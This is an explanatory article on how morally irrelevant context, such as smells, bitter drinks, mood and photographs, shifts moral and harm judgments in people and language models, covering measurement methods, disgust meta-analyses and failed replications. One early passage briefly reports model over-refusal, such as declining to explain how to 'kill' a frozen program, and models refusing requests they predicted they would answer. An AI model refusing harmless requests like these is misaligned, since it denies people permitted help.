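# How irrelevant context affects moral and harm judgments in people and AI models

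## What irrelevant context is and how its influence is measured

Irrelevant context is anything that accompanies a case but gives no reason to judge it differently. Psychologists have long studied how such context affects people's moral judgments, using bad smells, bitter drinks, film clips and passing moods. More recently, AI researchers have begun to run similar experiments on language models, which now moderate content, answer personal questions and refuse some requests.

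Suppose a man takes a bicycle from a neighbour's yard and sells it. A student reads about this in a room that smells of rotten fish and rates how wrong the act was. An AI model receives a photograph of garbage and then the same story. Neither the smell nor the photograph has anything to do with the theft. If the student rates the act more harshly than she would have in fresh air, or the model is more likely to answer "wrong" than it would be without the photograph, something other than the theft has influenced the judgment.

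Experiments have tested situations similar to both halves of the example. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scents of right and wrong*, had students judge acts of cruelty and uncleanness while near an open bottle of fishy essence. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, gave language models moral questions preceded by emotional stories and pictures, some of them about garbage.

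### Channels, feelings and verdicts

A channel is a route by which information reaches a judge. The student's channels are her senses, since she reads the story by sight and detects the fish by smell. A model's channels are the question text, any image, the system prompt (standing instructions a developer places before the user's message), the layout of the text, and sometimes a persona (a description of a character for the model to adopt).

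In a model, these routes merge early. A vision-language model takes images and text together and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides it into a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that joins them, and *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case. Software cuts the picture into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, and a small connecting network merges every two-by-two block of patches into one "visual token" with the same format as the tokens that represent pieces of words. The models in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compress images in the same ratio. A photograph of 560 by 560 pixels makes 1,600 patches and 400 visual tokens, which might precede a theft story of 60 text tokens. The language model then processes all these tokens as a single sequence,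 in which each position can draw on the positions before it, and most such models use the same parameters for both kinds of token. Other designs keep the image features separate and let the language model draw on them as it processes the text, or have no separate encoder, but they too combine the picture and the words before answering. Nothing in the architecture marks the garbage as irrelevant, so a model that ignores it does so because of its training.

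Psychologists also distinguish feelings by their source. In *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2016) imagine someone eating ice cream in a sunny park when a charity worker shows her a photograph of a starving seven-year-old. Her pity for the child is integral affect, a feeling that comes from considering what she has to decide about. Her good mood is incidental affect, a feeling whose cause has nothing to do with the case. She may mistake the mood for a reaction to the child, an error called misattribution. The student's disgust at the fish is likewise incidental, while disgust at the thief would be integral. Experiments on models vary the emotional content of the context, so they don't need to assume that a model feels anything. For models, the distinction is only about whether that content belongs to the case.

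Moral judgments, harm assessments and refusals are also distinct. A moral judgment is a verdict on whether an act is right, wrong or blameworthy. A harm assessment is a verdict on whether a request, text or image is dangerous or harmful. A refusal occurs when a model declines to do what a user asked, which is evidence of its harm assessment but not the same thing. Breaking a promise to a dead friend may be wrong without endangering anyone, and climbing without a rope is dangerous, though most people wouldn't call it wrong. A model can also refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, even though ending the program is neither wrong nor dangerous. Refusing a harmless request like this is called over-refusal.

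*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) provides some evidence of the gap between assessing harm and refusing. Gondil asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request and to rate its harm from one to five, then gave them the same request in a fresh conversation. The models refused requests that Gondil had classed as likely harmful only 57 percent of the time, but this could be because they disagreed with those labels. The wrong predictions are stronger evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 predicted a refusal and then complied 60 times, but predicted compliance and then refused only three times. Wrong predictions were also more likely when the model had rated the request as more harmful, though the correlation was modest (0.27). GPT-5.2, however, erred about equally in both directions.

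Studies of activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input, also support this. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that a model may refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that moral judgment, perceived harm and refusal are at least partly distinct inside open models, with differences between model families. So a photograph that makes a model refuse more often may not change its moral judgments, and a result about one of the three is weak evidence about the other two.

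### The invariance test

Write J(x, c) for the verdict of judge J on case x in context c. If neither c nor c′ gives any reason to change the verdict on x, then a sound judge should satisfy

J(x, c) = J(x, c′).

Here x is the bicycle theft, c is the garbage photograph, and c′ is a photograph of a blank wall or no photograph. J can be a category ("wrong"), a rating on a scale, or a probability. For models, a probability is often the better choice, because a model usually picks its answer at random from a distribution over possible words, so two different answers can come from the same distribution.

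A weakness of the test is that a judge that answers "wrong" to every question passes it perfectly. Invariance to irrelevant context is good only if the judge also responds to the things that should matter, and someone has to specify which things those are.

The experimenter decides which context counts as irrelevant, and that decision is itself a judgment. Suppose a model is shown a photograph and asked, "Is it safe to stand here while I adjust my camera?" The image is evidence, because the right answer is yes if it shows a lawn and no if it shows a cliff edge. A model that gave the same answer to both would be failing, however stable its answers looked. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark in *Multimodal Situational Safety* from pairs like this. They write the safety of a request as S(Q, V), a function of both the query and the visual context.

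The garbage photograph could also become relevant. If it showed the bicycle lying among the rubbish bags, it would suggest that the neighbour had thrown the bicycle out, which bears directly on whether the man stole anything. Relevance also depends on the judgment being made. The cliff edge matters a great deal when judging how dangerous it is to stand there, but it has no bearing on whether the man with the camera was right to lie to his sister that morning.

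Researchers take care to choose context that is morally irrelevant, but they can't prove that it is. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote everyday dilemmas and distinguished changes that should not affect the verdict, such as a different time of day, from changes that a reasonable judge might weigh, such as the narrator's admission of having reacted this way before. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and agreed that all of them preserved the central conflict. Shaw and colleagues screened their emotional material by hand. For a reader who thinks a given context did bear on the case, the result is weaker evidence that irrelevant context affects judgment.

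### Measuring a change

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which the verdict changes when the context changes. But a judge sometimes changes its verdict even when given exactly the same input again. How often this happens is the noise floor, and a flip rate means little without it. Suppose adding the garbage photograph flips a model's verdict on 16 of 200 stories, a flip rate of 8 percent, and rerunning the same stories unchanged flips 14, a noise floor of 7 percent. The photograph appears to account for two stories, or one percentage point, but chance alone routinely moves a rate of this size, on 200 cases, by about two percentage points.

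Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, made trivial edits to them and gave them to four models. The edits flipped 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is below the average noise floor of 8.3 percent, and they conclude that the effect lies largely within the noise. But the models differed. DeepSeek V3's flip rate was 8.2 percent, below its noise floor of 13.4 percent, while GPT-4.1's was 7.3 percent, above its floor of 3.9 percent.

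The floor is set too high for a direct comparison with the flip rate. It counts a dilemma whenever three identical runs are not unanimous, whereas a flip compares one new verdict with the majority of those three. Three runs disagree more often than two, and exactly one and a half times as often if the split is always between two verdicts. In that case, a comparable average floor would be about 5.5 percent or lower, and the trivial edits probably did have a small effect.

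Flip rates also throw away information, since a verdict can move a long way without crossing the line. Where a researcher has probabilities, two averages help:

- The mean absolute shift is the average size of the changes with their direction ignored.
- The net shift is the average with direction kept.

A model might start with a 0.80 probability of making the moral choice in each of four cases, then have probabilities of 0.95, 0.65, 0.90 and 0.70 after the photograph. The changes are +0.15, −0.15, +0.10 and −0.10. The mean absolute shift, which ignores the signs, is 0.125. The net shift is zero because the changes cancel, and the flip rate is zero because every probability is still above one half. The photograph therefore moved the model by 12.5 percentage points on average without making it more or less moral overall. Because the two averages can differ this much, Shaw and colleagues report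 both. A large absolute shift with little net shift means that the context pushes cases in different directions, while shifts of about equal size mean that it pushes nearly every case the same way.

Random errors inflate the mean absolute shift because positive and negative errors don't cancel as they do in a net shift. For example, if a researcher estimates each probability from 20 sampled answers and the true value is 0.80 both with and without the photograph, the two estimates will still differ by about 0.10 on average, which is most of the 0.125 in the example. Reading the probabilities directly from the model's output, as Shaw and colleagues did, removes this sampling error.

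Studies of people mostly report Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the groups' pooled standard deviation (roughly, how much individual answers typically vary within a group). If students in the foul room rate the theft 6.2 on average, students in a clean room rate it 5.8, and the pooled standard deviation is 1.6, then d is 0.4 / 1.6 = 0.25. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If ratings are normally distributed, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen student from the foul room rates the theft more harshly than one from the clean room about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the room had no effect.

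When the same people serve in both conditions, researchers often divide the average change by the standard deviation of the individual changes. The result is also called d, but it generally differs from the d based on the pooled standard deviation. Li and colleagues report this within-person version. If people's two ratings correlate at 0.8, a reported d of 0.41 corresponds to about 0.26 on the pooled scale. Neither version converts directly into a shift in a model's probabilities, because the unit of d is the spread among people.

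### Why an empty baseline is not enough

The effect of a photograph of garbage can be measured against two controls, one with no photograph and one with a neutral photograph. The neutral photograph is needed because adding any photograph lengthens the input, moves the question later in the sequence, and gives a model that was handling only text 400 visual tokens to process. Any of these changes might alter the answer. Comparing the two photographs separates the effect of the content from the effect of adding a photograph.

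Suppose the probability of the moral choice is 0.80 with no image, 0.72 with a photograph of a blank wall and 0.70 with a photograph of garbage. The garbage photograph lowers the probability by ten points compared with no image, but eight of those points come from the presence of a picture and only two from what it shows. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* (Barrios and Barrios, 2026) removes the content entirely by using a plain gray image of the same size as the real one, alongside a condition with no image. When the real context is an ordinary photograph, a dull photograph may be a fairer comparison, because a gray rectangle is an odd thing to show a model.

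In experiments on people, a neutral control can change how a result is interpreted. Li and colleagues tested 36 students three times each, with a fishy smell, a strawberry smell and plain water, so that everyone went through the same sniffing procedure. The students judged acts of cruelty, such as stepping on a kitten's tail, more harshly with the fishy smell than with strawberry (d = 0.41). The comparisons with water suggest that the pleasant smell may have caused this difference, if either smell did. Strawberry differed from water by 0.31 in the lenient direction, just short of statistical significance, while fish differed from water by only 0.12, which was not significant. Without the water condition, the result would have looked like evidence that disgust makes people harsher. The sample is too small to settle the question, since a rough 95 percent interval around the 0.12 runs from about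 −0.2 to 0.45. That range includes both no effect of the fishy smell and an effect as large as the difference between fish and strawberry.

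## Human experiments on disgust, taste, smell and mood

The experiment with the fishy essence belongs to a line of research that goes back to the early 1980s, and several of the best-known experiments were almost as small. They draw on a theory called affect as information, from the psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore, which holds that people often judge a thing by checking how they feel about it. This usually works, because a feeling that arises while someone considers a thing is usually a reaction to that thing. When the feeling has another source, people can misattribute it, as when the student in the foul room mistakes some of her disgust at the fish for a reaction to the bicycle thief.

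The theory predicts that she will judge the theft more harshly than she would in fresh air, and that the extra harshness will disappear once someone mentions the fish, even if she feels as queasy as before. The second prediction is more distinctive, because if the smell simply put her in a harsh frame of mind, knowing about the fish would not obviously make her judgment less harsh.

In Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, from 2001, a quick intuition, often an emotion, directly causes a moral verdict, and reasoning comes afterwards to justify it. Someone who hears about a case of incest feels a flash of revulsion, concludes that the act was wrong, and then looks for reasons. If feeling largely determines the verdict, revulsion from an unrelated source, such as a bad smell, should change verdicts considerably. The model is less definite about what happens when people learn where their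 revulsion came from. An older tradition, which psychologists associate with Lawrence Kohlberg, treats moral judgment mainly as the product of deliberation, so a smell should make little difference.

Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, separate three claims about disgust. The elicitation hypothesis is that wrongdoing makes people feel disgusted. The amplification hypothesis is that disgust makes people judge wrongdoing more harshly. The moralization hypothesis is that disgust alone can make people condemn an act they would otherwise find neutral. Evidence for elicitation doesn't establish the other two, because wrongdoing could disgust people even if a bad smell never changed their moral judgments.

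Much of the research is about disgust because it is a cleaner test of what a feeling does by itself. People can be disgusted by rotting meat without thinking that anyone has done wrong. Anger usually includes that thought, so an experimenter who makes people angry may also have given them a moral opinion.

### The founding experiments

The most famous experiment on misattribution was about happiness rather than morality. In a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore, interviewers telephoned people on sunny and rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People gave lower ratings on rainy days, but the difference largely disappeared when the interviewer, pretending to call from another city, first asked about the weather. After that question, people's reports of their current mood still varied with the weather, but they had apparently stopped treating that mood as evidence about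 their lives.

Schwarz and Clore had only about 14 people in each condition, and later researchers with far more data did not find an effect of that size. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared daily weather with the life satisfaction of more than a million Americans and found no reliable connection. Yap and colleagues (2017) ran nine further tests of whether mood changes life satisfaction ratings, and the effects were small or absent. Schwarz and Clore had picked particularly pleasant and unpleasant days, so the weather differed more in their study than in the ordinary variation Lucas and Lawless measured. Still, if the mood effect is this hard to find, there is little support for the claim that naming its source removes it.

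Thalia Wheatley and Haidt brought the idea to moral judgment in 2005. They hypnotized people to feel a pang of disgust when they read an ordinary word, "take" for some and "often" for others. Participants then rated short stories about wrongdoing, half of which contained their word. In these stories, which later experimenters often reused, a man sleeps with his second cousin, another cooks and eats his dead dog, a politician who condemns corruption accepts bribes, a lawyer looks for clients in an emergency room, a man shoplifts, and a student takes library books without checking them out. People rated an act as worse when the story contained their word. In the second experiment, the word also made them rate a neutral act as more wrong, and this effect (d = 0.81) was larger than the effect on wrongdoing (d = 0.25).

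In 2006, Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno showed participants either a comedy clip or a dull documentary, then gave them the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people is to push a large man into its path. Ten of the 41 people who saw the comedy approved of pushing him, compared with three of the 38 who saw the documentary. On the affect-as-information account, amusement offsets the bad feeling that the thought of pushing produces. The odds of approval were almost four times higher after the comedy, but the result depends on a few people. If four of those ten had answered the other way, approval would have been 15 percent after the comedy and 8 percent after the documentary. In 2011, Strohminger, Lewis and Meyer found that mirth made people more permissive, while elevation, the uplifting feeling of witnessing goodness, made them less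 so. Both feelings are pleasant, so good moods don't always make acts seem more acceptable.

Simone Schnall, Haidt, Clore and Alexander Jordan published the most influential set of disgust experiments in 2008. In one, they sprayed "fart spray" near participants. In others, participants wrote about a disgusting memory, watched the scene in *Trainspotting* where a drug addict searches a foul toilet, or worked at a filthy desk. According to Butterfill's *Moral Intuitions and Emotions*, the desk was stained and sticky and stood near an overflowing bin of pizza boxes and dirty-looking tissues.

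Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Jesse Prinz reported the largest effect in 2011. They gave 57 people a drink of Swedish Bitters (a herbal digestive), berry punch or water, and had them rate the six stories from Wheatley and Haidt on a scale from 0 to 100. After they excluded three people who had guessed the hypothesis, the average rating was 78.3 in the bitters group, 61.6 in the water group and 59.6 in the punch group. The difference between the bitters and water groups gives a d of 1.09, so a randomly chosen bitters drinker would be harsher than a randomly chosen water drinker about 78 percent of the time.

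Landy and Goodwin later put all the founding disgust experiments on the same scale, with everyone in each experiment included:

| Source of the disgust | Experimenters | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypnosis, first experiment | Wheatley and Haidt | 45 | 0.53 |
| Hypnosis, second experiment | Wheatley and Haidt | 63 | 0.25 |
| Foul spray | Schnall's team | 120 | 0.75 |
| Filthy desk | Schnall's team | 43 | 0.13 |
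| Disgusting memory | Schnall's team | 69 | 0.04 |
| Film clip | Schnall's team | 133 | 0.27 |
| Arm in slime (pilot) | Schnall's team | 43 | −0.12 |
| Bitter drink | Eskine's team | 54 | 1.16 |

The evidence in the table looks weaker than these experiments' reputation suggests. Schnall's team found the effects of the desk, the memory and the film only among people who scored high on "private body consciousness", a tendency to attend to one's own bodily sensations. That may be a real difference between people, and it fits the theory, since someone who doesn't notice her queasiness can't mistake it for something else. But a subgroup of a sample of 43 is very small, so a pattern found only there needs testing in a larger sample.

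The samples were also small, with 15 people in the bitter group and 21 in the water group. With groups of that size, a difference reaches statistical significance only if d is about 0.7 or more, so an experiment like this can only miss a small effect or exaggerate it.

### Fifty studies and a correction

Landy and Goodwin collected every published or unpublished experiment they could find in which researchers induced disgust unrelated to the case and then measured moral judgment. They combined 50 tests of whether such disgust amplifies moral judgment, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The average effect was d = 0.11, with a 95 percent interval from 0.04 to 0.19. By this estimate, disgust accounts for about 0.3 percent of the variation in people's moral judgments.

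The average effect was 0.17 in the 31 published studies and 0.03 in the 19 unpublished ones. Such a gap would appear if researchers and journals tended not to publish null results, though it was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). Landy and Goodwin also checked the published studies for signs of missing results. If none were missing, small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, because chance is as likely to lower a small study's result as to raise it, but the small published studies mostly fell above the average.

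To correct for this, they used trim-and-fill. Suppose the large studies cluster around 0.1 and two small studies found 0.5 and 0.7, but no small studies found similarly low values. The procedure sets the two unmatched studies aside and estimates the centre from the rest, which gives 0.1. It then puts the two back, adds two imaginary studies equally far below the centre, at −0.3 and −0.5, and averages the full set to get the corrected estimate. For the published disgust studies, the procedure added ten imaginary studies, which lowered the average from 0.17 to −0.01, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.10.

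The −0.01 is an estimate that depends on trim-and-fill's assumption that the lopsidedness comes from missing studies. Small studies could also find larger effects because their experimenters used stronger smells or supervised people more closely. Other statisticians object that the procedure removes too little bias, so Landy and Goodwin chose a version that adds more imaginary studies. The average of 0.03 in the unpublished studies is perhaps better evidence, because it doesn't depend on an assumption about what caused the lopsidedness. It is also hard to attribute that low average to failed treatments, since most of the unpublished studies confirmed that participants had felt disgusted.

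Some of the 50 studies also measured something other than moral judgment. Two of the largest effects (1.34 and 1.44) came from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Disgusted players rejected more unfair offers. Without the three studies of economic games, the average effect across the remaining studies falls to 0.08.

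Landy and Goodwin treat 0.11 as an upper bound on the effect of disgust, because some methods of inducing disgust may also provoke moral disapproval. The toilet scene in *Trainspotting* shows a drug addict, whom viewers may disapprove of, and a participant at a filthy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter who put her there. Either reaction could make participants judge the stories more harshly, even if disgust has no effect. Landy and Goodwin calculate that an experiment would need 1,299 people in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size, and none of the founding experiments came near that number.

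The results varied with the way experimenters produced disgust. Taste and smell had an average effect of 0.37 (interval 0.15 to 0.60), compared with 0.13 for sights and 0.04 for imagined or remembered events. Theories that trace disgust to the rejection of bad food would predict this pattern. But the figure for taste and smell comes from only eight effect sizes, some of them from the same experiments, and the large ones come from the bitter-drink study and the spray study. A second experiment with foul spray, by Ugazio, Lamm and Singer, found only 0.10 in 58 people, though Butterfill points out that they had changed the method. The largest taste or smell experiment on wrongdoing in the collection, unpublished and with 323 people, found −0.18.

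Landy and Goodwin also found that, across all the studies, disgust affected judgments of "purity" violations, such as eating a dead pet or sleeping with a relative, about as much as judgments of other violations. The effect was 0.10 for purity violations and 0.11 for other kinds. Several researchers had reported that disgust mainly affects purity judgments. In one of their experiments, the sound of someone vomiting made people harsher only about purity violations, while an irritating noise that made them angry affected their judgments of harm and unfairness.

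Schnall, Haidt and colleagues replied in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings* that the meta-analysis supported their findings and that its conclusions were wrong. According to Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, Schnall and colleagues argued, among other things, that taste is an especially powerful way to produce the effect and that the effect is stronger in people who don't see the link between the disgusting experience and the moral question. On this view, an average over all methods and participants mixes conditions where the effect should appear with conditions where it shouldn't. Landy and Goodwin (2015) stood by their conclusions in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*.

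Affect as information implies that people discount a feeling when they know its source, but this can also be used to explain away failed experiments. When the slime in the pilot experiment had no effect, Schnall's team suggested that it had been too disgusting, so participants knew why they felt sick and discounted the feeling. Landy and Goodwin object that anyone could say this about any failed experiment. Unless the theory specifies in advance how much disgust is too much, no result can count against it. The bitter drink experiment is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Someone who has just swallowed Swedish Bitters knows where the bad taste came from, yet this experiment produced one of the largest effects.

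### The bitter drink again

Ghelfi and colleagues repeated the bitter-drink experiment with the same six stories and 1,137 people, twenty times the original number. Eleven teams at eight universities in the United States and Europe ran the study and registered their plans in advance. Participants drank one dose before the first half of the stories and another before the second half. The experimenters told them that the study was about how arm movements affect thinking. The bitter drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 for disgust on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.4 for the water and 2.0 for the sweet drink.

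The average wrongness rating was 70.7 after bitters, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. The test statistics that Ghelfi and colleagues report imply a d of about 0.10 for bitter against water, with an interval from roughly −0.06 to 0.26, compared with 1.09 in the original experiment. For bitter against sweet, the d is about −0.05, compared with 1.22 originally. The original experiment had also suggested, on the basis of 19 people, that conservatives were especially susceptible. The new sample provided no good evidence of this, but it also had relatively few conservatives (162).

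One analysis was more favourable to the hypothesis. In a model that used each participant's data and allowed for differences between sites and political groups, people who drank bitters gave ratings 3.3 points higher than people who drank water, a statistically significant difference. But people who drank sweet punch were at least as harsh as those who drank bitters, even though they hadn't found their drink disgusting. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that if there is an effect, it may come from drinking anything with a flavour.

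In the experiment with fishy and strawberry smells, judgments were instead more lenient in the pleasant condition. The two experiments found opposite patterns, so they don't support a simple effect of pleasantness on judgment, and chance could explain both.

At the end of the replication, the experimenters asked participants what they thought the study was about. In the eight sites with usable answers, 58 percent had no idea, 36 percent had partly guessed and 6 percent had guessed correctly. Among those with no idea, participants given the bitter drink gave significantly higher ratings than those given water, by 4.5 points. Among the rest, the bitter-drink group's ratings were 3.6 points lower, but the difference was not significant. This pattern is roughly what the affect-as-information theory predicts, and it is the replication's best support for the theory.

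There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The experimenters could not randomly assign suspicion, and 61 percent of the bitter group had at least partly guessed, against 39 percent of the water group, so the comparison is between different sorts of people. Participants had also just rated how disgusting their drink was, so some may have guessed only after judging the stories. Even among those who had not guessed at all, ratings after the sweet drink (72.2) were almost the same as after the bitter one (72.4). If misattributed disgust explained the result, ratings after the sweet drink should have been similar to those after water.

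### Other large replications

Results from the other methods have mostly been no stronger. Johnson, Wortman and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Disgust on Moral Judgments*, tested 1,412 people in two samples and found no effect of disgust on the severity of moral judgments. Butterfill counts this as a convincing failure to replicate the experiment with disgusting memories. The study also gave the subgroup findings the larger test they needed, and found that people who were sensitive to their bodily states were no more affected than anyone else. An experiment with 1,412 people in two equal groups would have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.15, so a smaller effect is still possible.

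No one seems to have repeated the hypnosis experiment on this scale. The closest test in Landy and Goodwin's collection used conditioning instead of hypnosis to attach disgust to the word "part". It found a d of 0.11 in 61 people, too few to distinguish the effect from zero. The collection also includes two unpublished experiments that used a dirty work area, like the filthy desk, and found a d of 0.47 in 92 people and −0.22 in 76.

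Schnall, Jennifer Benton and Sophie Harvey reported in 2008 that cleanliness had the opposite effect to disgust. In their experiments, people judged wrongdoing less harshly if they had thought about cleanliness (d = −0.60) or had washed their hands after the *Trainspotting* clip (d = −0.85). Johnson, Cheung and Donnellan (2014), in *Does Cleanliness Influence Moral Judgments?*, repeated both experiments with three to five times as many people and found effects of −0.01 and 0.01.

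Schnall objected that the replication suffered from a ceiling effect. If many people give an act the worst possible rating, the scale can't show how much worse some of them think it is, so a real difference between groups may appear smaller or not at all. Yarkoni (2014), in *There is no ceiling effect in Johnson, Cheung, & Donnellan (2014)*, disputed that the replication had this problem. The objection would not apply to the bitter-drink replication, where average ratings were around 70 out of 100, well below the maximum.

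The moralization hypothesis initially looked more promising because Landy and Goodwin found a larger average effect on judgments of neutral acts (0.21) than on judgments of wrongdoing, though from only 13 studies. The experiments in *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* tested the hypothesis directly, first with 87 people and then with 510, who judged both neutral and wrong acts. Disgust did not affect their judgments of either kind of act. A Bayesian analysis, which can measure evidence for the absence of an effect, favoured no effect.

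Some null results are hard to interpret because the participants may not have felt disgusted. In *The null effect of recalling an experience to elicit disgust*, Matsuo, Mukai and Taknaka (2023) repeated a Japanese experiment in which 78 students had written about either a disgusting or an ordinary experience. The original effect was 0.88, but with 498 people online they found effects between −0.05 and 0.03. The people who had written about something disgusting reported no more disgust at the end than the others did, so the experiment can't show how disgust affects moral judgment. It does suggest that writing about a disgusting experience is a poor way to produce disgust online. In *Age and moral disgust*, a 2025 experiment, very brief exposure to disgusting pictures did not make judgments harsher, but this result needs the same caution because the experimenters didn't measure whether anyone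 felt disgusted.

Experiments on behavior, which may differ from judgment, have had similar results. In the three experiments in *Does Disgust Increase Unethical Behavior?* (2021), with 1,239 people in total, disgust did not make people behave less ethically, contrary to earlier reports.

### People who are easily disgusted

People who feel disgust readily tend to be harsher moral judges. This finding is much sturdier than the ones above, but easy to confuse with them. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 effect sizes from 72,443 people and found an average correlation of 0.23 between disgust sensitivity and moral condemnation. Disgust sensitivity thus accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in moral condemnation, many times more than Landy and Goodwin's estimate for passing disgust.

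The correlation doesn't show that feeling disgusted makes people harsher. Landy and Goodwin suggest that the causation could be reversed. Many disgusting things, such as dog mess on the pavement, are there because somebody broke a rule, so people who care a lot about rules may notice them more and feel disgusted more often. Political conservatism could also explain both traits, since conservatives tend to be more sensitive to disgust and, in some circumstances, more punitive.

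The link between disgust sensitivity and harsher moral judgment also does not seem specific to disgust or to morality. Landy and Piazza, in *Reevaluating Moral Disgust*, found that people who are sensitive to various other feelings also make harsher moral judgments, and that people who are sensitive to disgust also make more extreme judgments about things unrelated to morality. Perhaps some people react more strongly to everything, which would produce the correlation even if smells had no effect on moral judgments.

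The most recent large meta-analysis, *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Salvo, Ottaviani and Mancini, 2025), concludes that the amplification hypothesis is correct. Its average effect across 101 studies is 0.40 (Hedges' g, which is nearly the same as d), almost four times Landy and Goodwin's figure. However, 49 of the studies are correlational, and many of these measure disgust as a lasting trait rather than a passing feeling. The outcomes also include political orientation, religiosity and attitudes toward other groups, which are not judgments of an act.

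Mixing the two kinds of study could account for most of the gap, by a rough calculation. A correlation of 0.23 converts to a d of about 0.47. If 49 studies average 0.47 and the other 52 average 0.17, as the published experiments did in the earlier meta-analysis, the whole set averages about 0.32. Salvo and colleagues also included only peer-reviewed publications, which leaves out the unpublished experiments, whose effects averaged 0.03. Their methods include tests for publication bias but no correction for it. Butterfill, who at first could not explain the disagreement, now thinks Landy and Goodwin are roughly on the right track. Landy and Goodwin's estimate is the better one for the question of whether an irrelevant feeling changes verdicts.

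Landy's own primer, *What Does Disgust Have to Do With Moral Judgment?* (2025), describes a continuing debate among psychologists and offers several ways to reconcile the findings. One possibility is that disgust matters when the case itself provokes it. Butterfill no longer relies on the 2008 experiments but still accepts that disgust sometimes influences moral intuitions, because of 2019 work by Jessica Tracy, Conor Steckler and Gordon Heltzel. They found that people given ginger, which settles the stomach, judged some purity violations less harshly. Ginger presumably weakens the queasiness that the story causes, which is integral rather than incidental. Haidt could be right that such feelings are important even if a bad smell in the room has no effect on moral judgment.

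### How large an effect is still credible

The effect of incidental disgust on moral judgment is plausibly between zero and a d of about 0.1, and values above 0.2 are hard to defend. The unpublished experiments average 0.03. The large replication of the bitter-drink experiment found an effect of 0.10 when the control drink was water and none when it was punch. The average across all 50 studies is 0.11, which is probably inflated. There is less evidence on amusement and other moods, so the range of plausible effects is wider, but the original finding is no more secure than the disgust findings were.

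In the invented bicycle theft example, a d of 0.1 would mean that the foul room raised the average rating from 5.8 to 5.96 rather than 6.2. A randomly chosen student from the foul room would rate the theft more harshly than one from the clean room about 53 percent of the time.

The evidence that naming the source of a feeling removes its influence on moral judgment is weak. The idea comes from a very small experiment on life satisfaction, and the best evidence for it in moral judgment is a comparison between people who happened to guess a hypothesis and people who didn't. It is still a reasonable idea about how misattribution would work, but the effect barely appears even without a reminder of the feeling's source, so an experimenter can hardly show that a reminder cancels it.

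All these figures are net shifts, so they would show no effect if a smell made half the participants harsher and the other half more lenient by the same amount. Large samples have not confirmed that people split this way by body awareness or political orientation, the obvious candidates. But most of the experiments tested each person in only one condition, so they can't rule out a split by some other characteristic or show how far individual verdicts moved.

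## Photographs in mock trials and records of real judges

A photograph of a murder victim is part of the case, unlike the smells and drinks in the disgust experiments, which had nothing to do with the wrongdoing that participants judged. But the photograph may add no information to what jurors have already read, and if it still makes them more likely to convict, then seeing the picture has changed their verdict.

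### Gruesome photographs

Bright and Goodman-Delahunty (2006) varied written descriptions and photographs separately in *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion*. According to the Wisconsin Law Journal's *The grim power of grim evidence* (2007), just over 100 people read a summary of a murder trial, with the same facts for everyone. Some read a detailed description of the victim's wounds and others read a milder one. Some also saw photographs of the wounds, some saw neutral photographs, and some saw none.

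The gruesome wording affected neither emotions nor convictions. Photographs increased convictions, but nearly all of the increase came from having any photographs at all. Of those who saw photographs of the wounds, 41 percent voted to convict, compared with 38 percent of those who saw neutral photographs and 9 percent of those who saw none. With about 34 people in each group, the difference between gruesome and neutral photographs is about one juror. Comparing the gruesome photographs only with no photographs would have hidden how little the gruesome content added.

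The finding about words also conflicts with an earlier one. In 2004 the same researchers gave 68 psychology students a trial with or without gruesome verbal evidence. With it, 34.4 percent convicted, compared with 13.9 percent without it, which corresponds to 11 of 32 students and 5 of 36. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in twenty.

Grady and colleagues combined the available experiments in a 2018 meta-analysis. Guilty verdicts were slightly more common after gruesome photographs than after neutral ones. The difference was larger when the comparison group had seen no pictures, and the same pattern appeared in the 2006 experiment. The gore itself therefore probably increases guilty verdicts, but by much less than comparisons with no pictures suggest.

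In *Seeing red* (2017), Jessica Salerno used a tighter control by showing mock jurors the same gruesome photographs in either colour or black and white. Only the colour versions increased disgust and guilty verdicts. Both versions showed the same wounds, so it is hard to argue that the jurors who convicted had simply learned more about the crime.

In Salerno's second experiment, with 354 people, the colour photographs also made jurors less sensitive to the strength of the defence evidence. That is arguably worse than a general shift towards guilt, because the strength of the defence evidence should affect the verdict. Both results were stronger in people who were more aware of their bodily sensations. The large disgust replication that tested this trait found no such difference, so the trait's role here needs more testing.

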